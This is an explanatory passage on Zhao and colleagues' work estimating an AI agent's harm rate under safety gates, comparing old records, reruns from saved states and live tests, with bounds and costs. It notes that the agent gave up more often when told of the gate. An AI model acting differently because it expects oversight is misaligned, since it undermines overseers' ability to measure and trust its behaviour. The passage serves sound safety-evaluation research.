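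This reasoning holds only if nothing else about the system changes and the agent doesn't act differently because it expects the gate. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent about the gate in its instructions, it gave up in 181 of 400 episodes, more often than the old records predicted.

The records also have to show when any harm occurred. From 300 episodes, the researchers could show that the harm rate under a gate that ends episodes was at most 6.4%. Without the timing of the harm, the upper limit rose to 15.9%, because the harm might have come before the gate acted.

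For two gates that let the agent try again, 7,200 old episodes left wide ranges of possible harm rates. The researchers then restored saved states and reran only the blocked episodes from the point where the gate acted:

| | Old records alone | With reruns | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| Gate 2 | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

The reruns led to the same decisions as live tests of the two gates. Not counting the original 7,200 episodes, the reruns used half as many model calls as a live test large enough to reach those decisions reliably.

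Suppose the developer of the server agent has 2,995 clean episodes and adds a gate that ends some episodes early. Under Zhao and colleagues' assumptions, and provided that stopping does no harm itself, all the episodes stay clean, and the bound of 1 in 1,000 still holds without any reruns. If the gate instead lets the agent try again, and would have acted in 10% of the episodes, the developer has to rerun about 300 of them. If the reruns start halfway through, they would cost about $1,400 in total.

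The reruns would have to match live behavior very closely. In Zhao and colleagues' four comparisons, live harm was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher than predicted. These differences are small next to a harm rate of 16%, but even the smallest is as large as a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If imperfect restoration could shift the failure rate in the 300 reruns by one percentage point, it could shift the overall rate by 1 in 1,000, and no number of reruns would support the claim.

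A new model is a much larger change than a new gate. When Zhao and colleagues replayed 99 old episodes with the same inputs and random seeds, the original model reproduced all of them and a new model reproduced none. The old records therefore couldn't show how the new model would behave, and its developer would need to run new episodes from the first call.
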